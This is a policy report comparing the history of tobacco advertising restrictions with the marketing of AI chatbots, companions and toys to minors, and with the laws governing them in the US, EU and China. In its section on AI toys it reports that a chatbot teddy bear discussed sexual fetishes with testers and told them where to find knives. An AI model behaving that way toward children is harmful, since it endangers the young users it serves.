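Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. In July 1969, the tobacco industry's spokesman had told a Senate subcommittee that the industry was willing to end broadcast advertising by September 1970, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*. One likely reason is that broadcasters had to carry roughly one anti-smoking message for every five cigarette ads, an obligation that the ban ended.

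Tobacco companies first moved money into print, and later into promotions and shops. The Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994) reports that conventional advertising made up 82% of tobacco marketing spending in 1970 but only 17% in 1991. The table combines the book's totals with its percentages, and the figures are not adjusted for inflation. Food companies in Britain later moved their ads similarly, from children's programmes to adult ones.

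| US tobacco marketing | 1980 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $1.22 billion | $4.65 billion |
| Advertising, such as magazines and billboards | $0.82 billion | $0.79 billion |
| Promotion, such as coupons, gifts and payments to shops | $0.40 billion | $3.86 billion |

Tobacco companies' spending on advertising hardly changed in cash terms, while their spending on promotion grew almost tenfold. In 1991, 40% of all marketing money went on coupons, multi-packs and free gifts with a purchase. Another 25% went to retailers and wholesalers, partly in return for shelf space, and 7.4% went on advertising inside shops. In one survey, 42% of Californian shops near high schools displayed chewing tobacco next to sweets and snacks.

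As magazines' share of the money fell, the number of cigarette ads per issue fell in men's and women's magazines but stayed fairly stable in those with many young or African American readers. Cigarette brands also stayed on television through sport. During the broadcast of the 1989 Marlboro Grand Prix, the Marlboro logo was visible for 46 of 94 minutes.

In 1993 John Slade and colleagues estimated how many minors the new methods reached by telephoning a nationally representative sample of 1,047 people aged 12 to 17. Of these, 10.6% owned tobacco promotional items, about three each on average, and 7.6% had received mail from a tobacco company. This suggests that about 1.6 million teenagers were on the companies' mailing lists. Among smokers, 68.2% had taken part in a promotion, compared with 28.4% of non-smokers. That gap does not show that promotions cause smoking, since many smokers collected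 the coupons from packets they had bought anyway.

### The Master Settlement Agreement of 1998

In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies settled lawsuits with the attorneys general of 46 states. They agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years and to stop targeting people under 18. The Master Settlement Agreement also banned cartoons, billboards, branded clothing and advertising on public transport, and it limited sponsorship. Unlike the 1964 code, it gave the states power to enforce these promises in court.

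The tobacco settlement banned outdoor advertising but not advertising in magazines or shops. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, predicted that the outdoor ban would probably have little effect on total advertising or smoking. They expected more from the settlement's $1.5 billion for public education, which they estimated could reduce tobacco use by about 2%.

For a 2001 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Charles King and Michael Siegel tracked advertising spending on 15 cigarette brands in 38 magazines. They defined a "youth brand" as one that more than 5% of smokers in the eighth, tenth and twelfth grades used. A "youth magazine" had at least two million readers aged 12 to 17, or at least 15% of its readers in that age group. The figures below are in millions of dollars at 2000 prices.

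| Magazine advertising | 1995 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 brands, all 38 magazines | 238.2 | 219.3 | 291.1 | 216.9 |
| Youth brands in youth magazines | 56.4 | 58.5 | 67.4 | 59.6 |

Total spending rose by a third in 1999, the year the billboards came down, and spending on youth brands in youth magazines rose by 15%. Both fell in 2000, when Philip Morris announced that it would withdraw from magazines with many young readers. Even so, ads for youth brands reached more than 80% of young Americans that year, an average of 17 times each. That equals at least 1,360 gross rating points (GRPs), or nearly 14 ads per young person when those the ads didn't reach are included.

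The shift to shops lasted longer. Melanie Wakefield and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 shops before and after the billboard ban and found that tobacco advertising and promotions in them had increased. According to the FTC, spending on cigarette marketing rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, when price discounts made up more than 70% of the total. In a review of marketing restrictions around the world, Henriksen describes shops as the least regulated channel.

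The states enforced the marketing restrictions in court. In 2002 a California judge ordered R.J. Reynolds to pay $20 million because its magazine ads had reached too many teenagers, and the company eventually settled for $17.25 million. Smoking among American high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003. The restrictions may have contributed, but the companies had also raised prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed their settlement with the states, and teenagers are sensitive to price.

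### Full and partial bans

If tobacco companies respond to a narrow ban by moving their advertising to other media, bans should have little effect until few other media remain. Saffer and Chaloupka tested this in 22 rich countries. They counted how many of seven media each country had banned tobacco companies from using: television, radio, print, outdoor advertising, cinema, shops and sponsorship. They classed bans in three or four media as limited and bans in five or more as comprehensive. They estimated that comprehensive bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3% and that limited bans had little or no effect.

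Blecher (2008), in *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption in developing countries*, applied the same categories to 51 countries between 1990 and 2003. The basic model is:

ln C = a + b₁ ln P + b₂ ln Y + b₃ L + b₄ F

C is cigarette consumption per adult, P is price and Y is income per person. L equals 1 in years when a country has a limited ban, F equals 1 when it has a comprehensive one, and both are otherwise 0. The model also includes an adjustment for each country to remove lasting national differences, and some versions include one for each year to remove worldwide trends. Because the model uses logarithms, a value of −0.067 for b₄ means that consumption is about 6.7% lower under a comprehensive ban than under weak rules or none.

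The table also includes the economist Jon Nelson's 2003 critique of this research and the US National Cancer Institute's 2016 analysis, which appears in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Comprehensive Bans on Tobacco Advertising, Promotion, and Sponsorship Effectively Decrease Tobacco Use* (2026).

| Study | Countries | Comprehensive ban | Limited or partial ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saffer and Chaloupka | 22 rich | −6.3% | Little or no effect |
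| Blecher, all countries | 51 | −6.7% | −2.6%, not significant |
| Blecher, developing countries | 29 | −23.5% | −13.6% |
| Nelson | 20 rich | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| National Cancer Institute | 66 | −11.7% | No significant effect |

Blecher suggests that bans work better in poorer countries because smokers there know less about the health risks and so respond more to advertising. The effects in these countries are large enough that reading the coefficients directly as percentages overstates them, and the exact figures are falls of about 21% and 13%. The 13% figure is for limited bans, which hardly any developing countries had, so it depends on very few cases.

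The 6.7% result for all countries is also fragile. It is significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than the usual 5%. When Blecher allowed for addiction by including the previous year's consumption in the model, neither kind of ban had a significant effect across all countries. In developing countries, comprehensive bans had a small effect, again significant only at the 10% level.

Nelson's main objection is that smoking often falls first, and governments ban advertising once smokers have become too few to put up much political resistance. A country with a ban would then have lower consumption even if the ban did nothing. Saffer and Chaloupka left out the years before 1984 because few countries changed their bans in that period, but Nelson noticed that they found a significant effect only with those years excluded. An earlier critic, Michael Stewart, had found that bans were associated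 with a 3.8% rise in consumption, though he had worked as a consultant for European cigarette manufacturers.

Blecher replies that Nelson reported his results selectively and did not adjust for worldwide changes from year to year, such as growing public disapproval of smoking. But Blecher's own addiction model gives Nelson some support. Governments also tend to introduce bans together with warning labels, smoke-free laws and higher taxes, and these models adjust only for price.

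*Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 24 studies of tobacco consumption over time. Eighteen found lower consumption under a ban, and in ten of those the difference was significant. But 15 of the 24 studies examined the American broadcast ban, and only five of those found a significant fall. That ban covered only two media and would count as weak on Saffer and Chaloupka's scale, so the mixed results are better evidence about narrow bans than about broad ones.

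*Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides the newest pooled estimate, from 16 studies that measured individuals' smoking instead of national sales. Under bans, the odds of being a current smoker were 20% lower (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.95). At those odds, if 25% of people would smoke without a ban, about 21% would smoke with one. The risk of starting to smoke, which matters most for children, was 37% lower (hazard ratio 0.63, 0.48 to 0.82). The researchers found no link between bans and quitting.

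The individual results varied widely, and only four studies measured how many people started smoking. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, notes that most of the 16 studies were observational and had no direct comparison group, and that most examined partial bans. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids nonetheless cites the overall result as evidence for comprehensive bans.

The finding that partial bans have an effect seems to contradict the older studies, probably because the definition of a partial ban has changed. Saffer and Chaloupka called a ban comprehensive if it covered five of seven media. Today's international standard also covers shop displays, the internet and indirect promotion, so researchers may now class a fairly broad law as partial. On balance, broad bans probably reduce smoking, and narrow ones do much less. The size of the effect in rich countries is uncertain and may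 be only a few per cent of consumption.

### The definition in the tobacco convention

Most countries have committed to broad bans under the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that took effect in 2005. Article 13 requires each party to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, as far as its constitution allows. The convention defines advertising and promotion as any form of commercial communication, recommendation or action with "the aim, effect or likely effect of promoting a tobacco product" or tobacco use, directly or indirectly.

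This wording closes several gaps left by rules that list specific media. WHO's *Marketing bans* (2017) describes how companies got round such rules with sponsorship, incentives for retailers, promotional packaging and brand stretching (putting a cigarette brand on other products). The convention's definition doesn't list media, so it also covers a racing car in Marlboro colours, which promotes the brand indirectly, and a payment to a shop for a prominent display, which is a commercial action.

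The word "effect" also means that regulators don't have to prove what a company intended. R.J. Reynolds could deny that it had designed Joe Camel for children, and lawyers needed internal documents to show otherwise. Regulators who have to judge only an ad's effect can rely on surveys of who recognises and responds to it. The word "likely" lets them act before a campaign has had time to work.

Japan, by contrast, has no law against tobacco advertising and relies largely on the industry's own criteria. These criteria do not apply to corporate advertising or to campaigns on smoking manners and preventing underage smoking, according to *The status and future directions of comprehensive tobacco control policies*. A company can therefore keep its name in public view as long as it does not advertise cigarettes. Under the convention's definition, regulators could ask whether such a campaign was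 likely to promote smoking.

A broad definition still has to be written into law and enforced. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids counts at least 68 countries with comprehensive legislation, but by a stricter count only 17 of the convention's 182 parties have banned every type of promotion the convention lists. In surveys of adolescents in 15 countries, between 18.2% and 34.3% had seen tobacco promotion online, including in countries with bans. The United States has never ratified the convention, and its free speech law limits how far it could comply, as the Supreme Court showed in *Lorillard v. Reilly*.

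The definition covers almost any kind of promotion, but only for tobacco products, which the convention defines as products made at least partly from tobacco leaf. That leaves room for dispute over whether it covers e-cigarettes, which heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine.

### Juul and the rules for cigarettes

Juul, an e-cigarette that looks like a USB stick, went on sale in the United States in June 2015. Its launch campaign showed young models against bright backgrounds, and the company promoted the product through parties, social media and paid influencers. Most American rules on tobacco marketing applied only to cigarettes or to the companies that had signed the 1998 settlement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had gained authority over cigarettes in 2009, did not extend its rules to e-cigarettes until August 2016.

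| Technique | American rule for cigarettes | Juul |
|---|---|---|
| Television advertising | Banned since 1971 | National campaign in 2019 |
| Billboards | Banned under the 1998 settlement | Times Square in 2015 |
| Free samples | Banned since 2010 | Launch events in 2015 |
| Sweet and fruit flavours | Banned since 2009 | Mango, fruit and crème brûlée |

In 2020 the attorney general of Massachusetts alleged that Juul had also bought advertising on websites for children and teenagers, including Nickelodeon, Cartoon Network and *Seventeen* magazine. In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019. Advertising was probably only part of the cause. Juul's e-cigarettes were easy to hide and delivered a lot of nicotine, and users posted about them without payment. Users kept posting after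 the company closed its American Facebook and Instagram accounts in November 2018.

Restrictions on Juul's marketing came mainly through lawsuits. The company agreed to pay $438.5 million to more than 30 states and territories in September 2022, and another $462 million to six states and the District of Columbia in April 2023. Under the 2022 agreement, it could not use cartoons, paid influencers or billboards, show anyone under 35 in its marketing, or advertise in any outlet where adults made up less than 85% of the audience. These terms resemble those of the 1998 tobacco settlement, but they came seven years after Juul's launch and three years after it had suspended most of its American advertising.

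The agreements also bound only one company. By 2022, Puff Bar, a disposable e-cigarette from another manufacturer, had overtaken Juul as the brand students most often named as their usual one.

Some countries have instead extended their general bans on tobacco marketing to e-cigarettes. A 2025 analysis cited by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids found that young people were less likely to use e-cigarettes in countries whose bans covered both these products and digital media. The analysis compared countries at a single point in time, so it cannot show that the bans caused the difference. Governments that act early on e-cigarette marketing may also restrict sales or flavours, which could also reduce use.

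## How AI products are promoted to minors and which rules apply

Most American rules on tobacco marketing did not cover Juul when it launched, but some states already have laws written for chatbots. California and New York each had a law on AI companions by the end of 2025 and passed a stricter one in 2026. Most of the new rules govern how a chatbot behaves once a child is using it, and few cover how companies persuade children to start.

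Advertising for AI products, such as an Instagram ad for a companion app, is also subject to different rules from advertising inside them, such as an ad for running shoes below a ChatGPT answer.

### Channels of promotion

Companion apps buy ads in games and on social media. The ad for Dialogue: AI Friend Chat Bot that appeared in a mobile game in April 2025 is well documented because the ASA published its ruling. Ads on social media leave less of a record, and some get past the platforms' checks. In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind CrushAI, an app that makes fake nude images, for repeatedly evading its ad review on Facebook and Instagram. The makers of sexualised companions could use the same methods, though CrushAI is not itself a companion app.

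By early 2026, companies including Google and Microsoft were also paying influencers to promote their AI tools. These campaigns can reach minors without targeting them, since an influencer who films study tips for university students is likely to have followers who are still at school.

Companies also aim price promotions at students. In spring 2025 OpenAI gave college students in the United States and Canada free access to its paid ChatGPT plan until the end of May. Google then offered American college students aged 18 or over its own paid plan free until the summer of 2026. Like the free cigarettes that the tobacco code of 1964 barred from campuses, these offers aim to form a habit at an age when people are choosing brands. Google's age limit excludes most minors from the discount, but they can still see it advertised.

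A company that already has young users can reach them without buying ads. Meta has built its Meta AI assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, where users can ignore it but not remove it. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, but it left the assistant in place. Google told parents in May 2025 that children under 13 with supervised accounts would be able to use its Gemini chatbot, and parents who objected had to switch it off. Counts of advertisements miss this kind of promotion, although children may see a button in an app they open every day more often than any commercial.

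Companies can also build a version of the product for young people. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for ages 13 to 17. The company automatically places users in this version if they give an age in that range or its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, describes limits on romantic and sexual chats and on content about suicide and self-harm. Teenagers get reminders to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and families can set "Quiet Hours" when the chatbot is unavailable, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

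These restrictions are real, but they also help to sell the product. OpenAI presents the teenage version as "built for learning", which is likely to reassure parents and schools. Chilean soft drink companies similarly kept their brands in front of children by advertising sugar-free versions. In both cases the child may get a better product, and the company keeps a young customer.

App stores influence parents through age ratings, which depend largely on developers' answers to a questionnaire. In July 2025 the AI company xAI added Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, to its Grok app, which Apple's store rated at the time as suitable from age 12. Later that month Apple announced a new scale with ratings of 13+, 16+ and 18+ for older children and adults. Ratings also affect promotion, because Apple's store avoids featuring apps to children who are too young for them. A developer that gives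 its app too low an age rating therefore gains visibility among children as well as parents' trust.

AI toys are the clearest case of marketing to young children. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that in its tests Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, discussed sexual fetishes and told testers where to find knives. The bear ran on an OpenAI model, even though OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access after the report. A supplier's age limit can therefore stop applying when another company puts the same technology into a toy. Senator Steve Padilla, the Californian legislator behind a ban on such toys, complained in his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* that they had "flooded" the market without proper safeguards.

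### What researchers have measured

Evidence on how often minors see this promotion is scarce. Journalists and lawmakers usually cite figures on chatbot use instead. A 2025 study by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, found that more than 70% of American teenagers had turned to AI chatbots for companionship and that half used AI companions regularly, as Ortutay reports. The Pew Research Center found in December 2025 that nearly a third of American teenagers used chatbots every day and that ChatGPT was the most popular.

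Minors' use of AI products is a poor guide to their exposure to ads. A teenager may start using an AI companion because a friend recommended it, or may see fifty ads and never install the app. If minors used these products heavily but saw few ads, that would suggest that default placement and word of mouth matter most, and that restricting ads would achieve little. Nobody can tell whether this is so without data on exposure.

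The companies themselves may provide some relevant data. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven of them, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI's owner, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement and how they use advertising to inform users and parents about the chatbots' intended audiences and risks.

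Researchers outside the companies have begun to study advertising inside chatbots. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. To learn instead how many children see ads for ChatGPT, researchers could adapt the screen recordings that food researchers made in Mexico and Australia. Recordings would capture influencers' posts and chatbot buttons as well as paid ads, although the researchers would have to decide whether a button counts as marketing.

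### Company policies on advertising inside chatbots

OpenAI's policy is the most detailed. The company shows ads to adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, placing them below answers with the advertiser's name. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* excludes from advertising any account that the company identifies as belonging to someone under 18, based on the age on the account and, where available, a system that predicts age. OpenAI's *Ad policies* also rules out ads in certain conversations about personal hardship or emotional vulnerability, whatever the user's age.

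The exclusion depends on OpenAI knowing who is using the chatbot. People can use ChatGPT without logging in, and OpenAI says that ads in this mode are "appropriate for all audiences". A 12-year-old who opens ChatGPT in a browser without an account may see ads, though not for products that OpenAI limits to adults. A child using a parent's account may see them too, unless the age prediction system identifies the user as a minor. Domino's had the same difficulty knowing who was watching its cookie ad on YouTube.

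Other companies have taken different approaches:

- Anthropic said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no ads. Its terms also require users to be at least 18.
- Meta began in December 2025 to use people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Under a rule it introduced in 2023, advertisers can use only age and location to reach teenagers on those platforms.
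- Google has since 2021 blocked advertisers from targeting people under 18 by age, gender or interests.

Each of these policies is in effect a voluntary code with one signatory. It can be stricter than the law, but the company can change it at any time. Food pledges bind several competitors to similar terms, so each company loses less business by complying. If one large chatbot company began to advertise to teenagers, its rivals would have to decide whether to give up the same revenue.

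### Which rules govern advertising and which govern the product

The table shows the main measures in early December 2026. New York's newer law and two of California's were not yet in force.

| Measure | In force | What it governs | Whom it protects | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: advertising codes | Yes | Advertising for any product | All consumers, with extra rules for children | The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) |
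| US: Children's Advertising Review Unit guidelines | Yes, voluntary | Advertising and online data collection | Children under 13 | The Review Unit, which can refer cases to the FTC |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Yes | Profiling-based ads on online platforms, and minors' safety there | Minors | European Commission and national regulators |
| China: rules on AI companions | Yes | The product | All users, with extra rules for minors | Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities |
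| California: SB 243 | Yes | The product | All users, with extra rules for known minors | People who suffer injury, through lawsuits |
| California: SB 1119 | Main duties from July 2027 | The product and ads inside it | Minors | Public prosecutors, and families in some cases |
| California: SB 867 | From January 2027 | Manufacture and sale of AI toys | Children under 16 | People who suffer injury, through lawsuits |
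| New York: 2025 law | Yes | The product | All users | State attorney general |
| New York: S. 9051-B | From January 2027 | The product | Minors, and users whose age the company has not checked | State attorney general |

Only the British codes and the Review Unit's guidelines deal with the content of chatbot ads. The European ban concerns how advertisers select minors to see an ad, and California's SB 1119 concerns ads shown while someone is using a chatbot.

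### American guidance and the European ban on profiling

The Children's Advertising Review Unit belongs to BBB National Programs, the non-profit that also runs the American food pledge. The unit's guidelines cover advertising of any product to children under 13. In May 2024 the unit warned companies that the guidelines also apply to their use of AI. Among other things, companies must not use AI to blur fantasy and reality, or to mislead children into thinking they have a relationship with a brand, a brand character or an endorser.

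The warning was mainly about AI used to make ads and collect data, but its point about relationships matters more for AI companions and toys, whose makers are selling friendship. An ad that called a talking bear a child's best friend could mislead in the way the Review Unit describes, even if it accurately showed what the toy does.

In 2025 the Review Unit followed the warning with a risk matrix that helps companies and policymakers weigh the dangers of generative AI for children, such as deceptive advertising, manipulation and loss of privacy. The matrix is guidance and adds no duties to the guidelines. Neither document covers teenagers, so ads for ChatGPT for Teens would normally fall outside both.

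Chatbot ads shown to American teenagers are mostly subject to general consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to deceive buyers. State attorneys general have begun to use these laws against chatbot companies. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Such cases usually come after the marketing has had its effect, as the Juul settlements did.

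Article 28 of the European Union's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling when they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. If TikTok knows that a user is 15, for example, it may not use her viewing to infer that she is lonely and show her an ad for a companion app on that basis. It may still show her the ad because she is watching a video about chatbots, since that doesn't require profiling her.

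The ban also does not require platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor. It applies only to online platforms, meaning services that spread users' content to the public. It clearly covers ads for chatbots on a social network such as Instagram, but it may not cover ads inside a chatbot that answers each user privately.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors advise platforms not to turn chatbots on by default for minors or entice minors to use them. They are one of the few official texts to treat a button inside an app as something that needs restricting, but they are not binding.

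### California's laws of 2025 and 2026

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots themselves. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots, simple voice assistants and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

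A company that knows a user is a minor must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The law also requires a notice, wherever users open the chatbot, that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". This notice is the law's closest equivalent to the health warning on a cigarette packet, but it does not have to appear in ads, so a child may see it only after an ad has persuaded them to open the chatbot.

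In September 2026 California replaced the duties to known minors with a much longer set in SB 1119. The law is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the law. It applies to everyone under 18, and companies must either determine a user's age or give every user the protections for children.

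*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) has a section on ads shown to children inside companion chatbots. It bans "cross-context behavioral advertising", or ads chosen based on what someone does on other companies' sites and apps. It also bans companies from using personal information from a child's chats to target that child. But it allows "age-appropriate contextual advertising", which can use the child's age, rough location and device, and any interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. The company must label every ad clearly and may not use this information to build a profile.

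Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that her acne makes her feel ugly and asks which face wash to buy. The table applies the rules to four possible ads.

| Ad | Probably legal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A face wash, shown during the same session | Yes, if labelled | She expressed an interest in the product |
| A beauty treatment, because she said she felt ugly | No | It uses personal information from her chat |
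| A face wash on Thursday, because the company recorded Monday's interest | No | It draws on a profile of her |
| Make-up, because she looked at it in an online shop | No | It uses her activity on another company's site |

The line between the first two ads may be hard to draw, because children often mention a product and a worry in the same sentence. The law also doesn't define "age-appropriate" or set nutrition criteria, so it might well be legal to show a chocolate ad to a ten-year-old who has just asked about snacks. OpenAI supported the law, but its own policy is stricter and bars ads on accounts it identifies as belonging to minors.

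In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media put forward an earlier, narrower proposal, a ballot measure called the *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). It defined "child targeted advertising" only as cross-context behavioral advertising, which excludes ads based on what a child tells the chatbot itself. SB 1119 covers those ads too. This matters because a chatbot company is likely to learn more from a child's chats than from the shops the child visits.

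SB 1119 also limits how companies promote a chatbot to children who already use it. They must turn off push notifications by default and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to return frequently, discouraging breaks, or asking for gifts or purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship. The rule on advertising in conversations exempts product recommendations that a user explicitly asks for. These provisions do not restrict ads that bring in new users.

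SB 1119 may leave a six-month gap in some protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties to known minors without setting a delayed date, so the deletion should take effect in January 2027 with most other Californian laws passed in 2026. The new duties on chatbot behaviour and advertising do not begin until 1 July 2027. Until then, neither law would require break reminders or specific measures against sexually explicit images for minors. Duties that apply to all users, such as having a protocol on suicide and self-harm, remain in force.

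Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of SB 1119 and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over some violations, including failing to take reasonable measures against unlawful ads in conversations. If the harm is financial, it must exceed $1,000.

AI toys are subject to a simpler rule. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) describes a ban until January 2031 on making or selling toys that contain companion chatbots. A toy is a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16, so advertising can determine whether the ban applies. If a company sells a talking robot as an office gadget but its ads show children playing with it, those ads are evidence that the robot is a toy. The law does not ban the ads themselves, so Californian children may still see promotions for toys that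 are legal to sell elsewhere.

### New York's law of 28 October 2026

New York already had a law on AI companions when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new one. Since November 2025, the earlier law has required companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). The new law leaves these requirements in place and adds restrictions for minors.

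The signed text is New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). It covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation and adapts its answers to the user, so it applies to general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as to companions. It lists twelve "unsafe" features, which fall into these groups:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions, claiming a personal or professional relationship or a position of authority, or deceiving minors about its mechanical nature;
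- giving personal opinions, making emotional appeals, flattering the user, or asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings;
- using health or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before;
- promoting self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, or producing sexually explicit content;
- putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails;
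- simulating companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies through regulations.

A company may offer these features only if it does not know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. It therefore may not offer them to a user who has told the chatbot that she is 15. It also may not offer them to a user who has only entered a birth date that makes him 25, because under the law's default rules a user's own word can prove only that the user is a minor. A user who has passed an age check can have all the features that are legal for adults. *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the governor's office reads the law the same way.

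Until the state's regulations on age checks take effect, companies must offer more than one way to check age. At least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

Some public descriptions of the law differ from its text. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed "to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. The law restricts the use of such information in later conversations but does not directly ban storing it. Several reports also say that companies must verify users' ages, but the main prohibition would not affect a company that removed all twelve features for everyone. Removing features such as opinions and flattery might make it harder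 to keep adult users.

New York's law has no clause on advertising. Hochul said at the signing that no company "should be peddling chatbots to kids" that encourage self-harm or pretend to be their friends. But the law counts the features as unsafe only during an interaction between a user and a chatbot. It would cover a chatbot that told a minor it was their AI girlfriend, but not a video ad like the British one in which a character says this to the viewer.

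The law may still limit advertising inside chatbots indirectly. A chatbot that recommended trainers to a child as its own favourite would be giving a personal opinion. A company that chose ads based on a previous conversation might be using personal information from an earlier session. Whether the law covers the second case probably depends on whether a court treats choosing ads as a feature of the chatbot.

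The restrictions include a wide exemption for chatbots that companies provide solely for customer service or to give information about their products, as long as the chatbots cannot discuss anything else. A fast-food chain could therefore offer teenagers a chatbot mascot that flatters them and recommends burgers, if it talked only about the menu. General laws against deception would still apply.

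The attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The state can also ask a court to order a company to stop, return money or profits, pay damages, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The attorney general must run a website for complaints, and contracts that waive a company's liability are void. Unlike California's laws, this law gives families no new right to sue.

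Critics mainly object that the law is too broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, an AI maths tutor that tells a pupil she has asked a great question may be flattering her. Stanciuc reports that an industry group warned the law could cut teenagers off from tutoring tools. A tutor limited to one subject might qualify for the exemption for research and technical assistance, but a general chatbot used for homework would not. California's SB 1119 is narrower on this point because it targets only "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

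### China's rules on AI companions

China's 2026 rules also focus on the product. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft covering AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft required companies to provide a mode for minors, with time limits and regular reminders that the chatbot is not a person. It also required them to get a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship, and to switch users they suspected were minors into the minors' mode.

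The draft also gave guardians tools to block particular characters and prevent spending. In California, a parent's consent can loosen the default limits on a chatbot that a minor is already allowed to use, whereas the Chinese draft required consent before the emotional service began. Such a requirement could weaken the effect of advertising without restricting any ads, because a child who responded to a promotion would still need an adult's agreement. Food codes have no real equivalent, since a child with pocket money can buy chocolate without an adult's agreement.

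By July 2026, twelve American states had passed some form of law on consumer chatbots, according to LaCasse. Gluck expects other legislatures to consider California's and New York's approaches as models in 2027. Of the two, only California's has a rule on advertising, and it covers only what children see after they open the chatbot.

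## Defining the child, the audience and the product

A law on advertising chatbots to minors would have to define a child, a child audience and the products it covers. Food codes have defined all three in several ways, and these definitions largely determine how much advertising the codes restrict.

### Age cut-offs

*Marketing of food, non-alcoholic, and alcoholic beverages* (Grammatikaki, Sarasa-Renedo and colleagues, 2019) reviews marketing codes in Europe and elsewhere for the European Commission. Most of the food codes set the age limit for protection between 12 and 14. Alcohol codes usually set it between 16 and 18, and some use the national drinking age, which is 20 in Lithuania.

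American surveys of chatbot use mostly cover people aged 13 to 17. The table shows how many of those five one-year age groups each cut-off would protect.

| Who counts as a child | Example | Year groups protected, ages 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Austrian advertising industry's code | None |
| Under 13 | Quebec's law; the current American food pledge | None |
| Under 14 | Chile's law | One |
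| Under 16 | British rule on unhealthy food ads | Three |
| Under 18 | Ireland's code for broadcast advertising to children | All five |

A code that covered only children under 13 would not protect teenagers, though more than half of the 13- to 17-year-olds in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey used AI companions regularly. It would mainly protect children who are already too young to use ChatGPT under OpenAI's rules.

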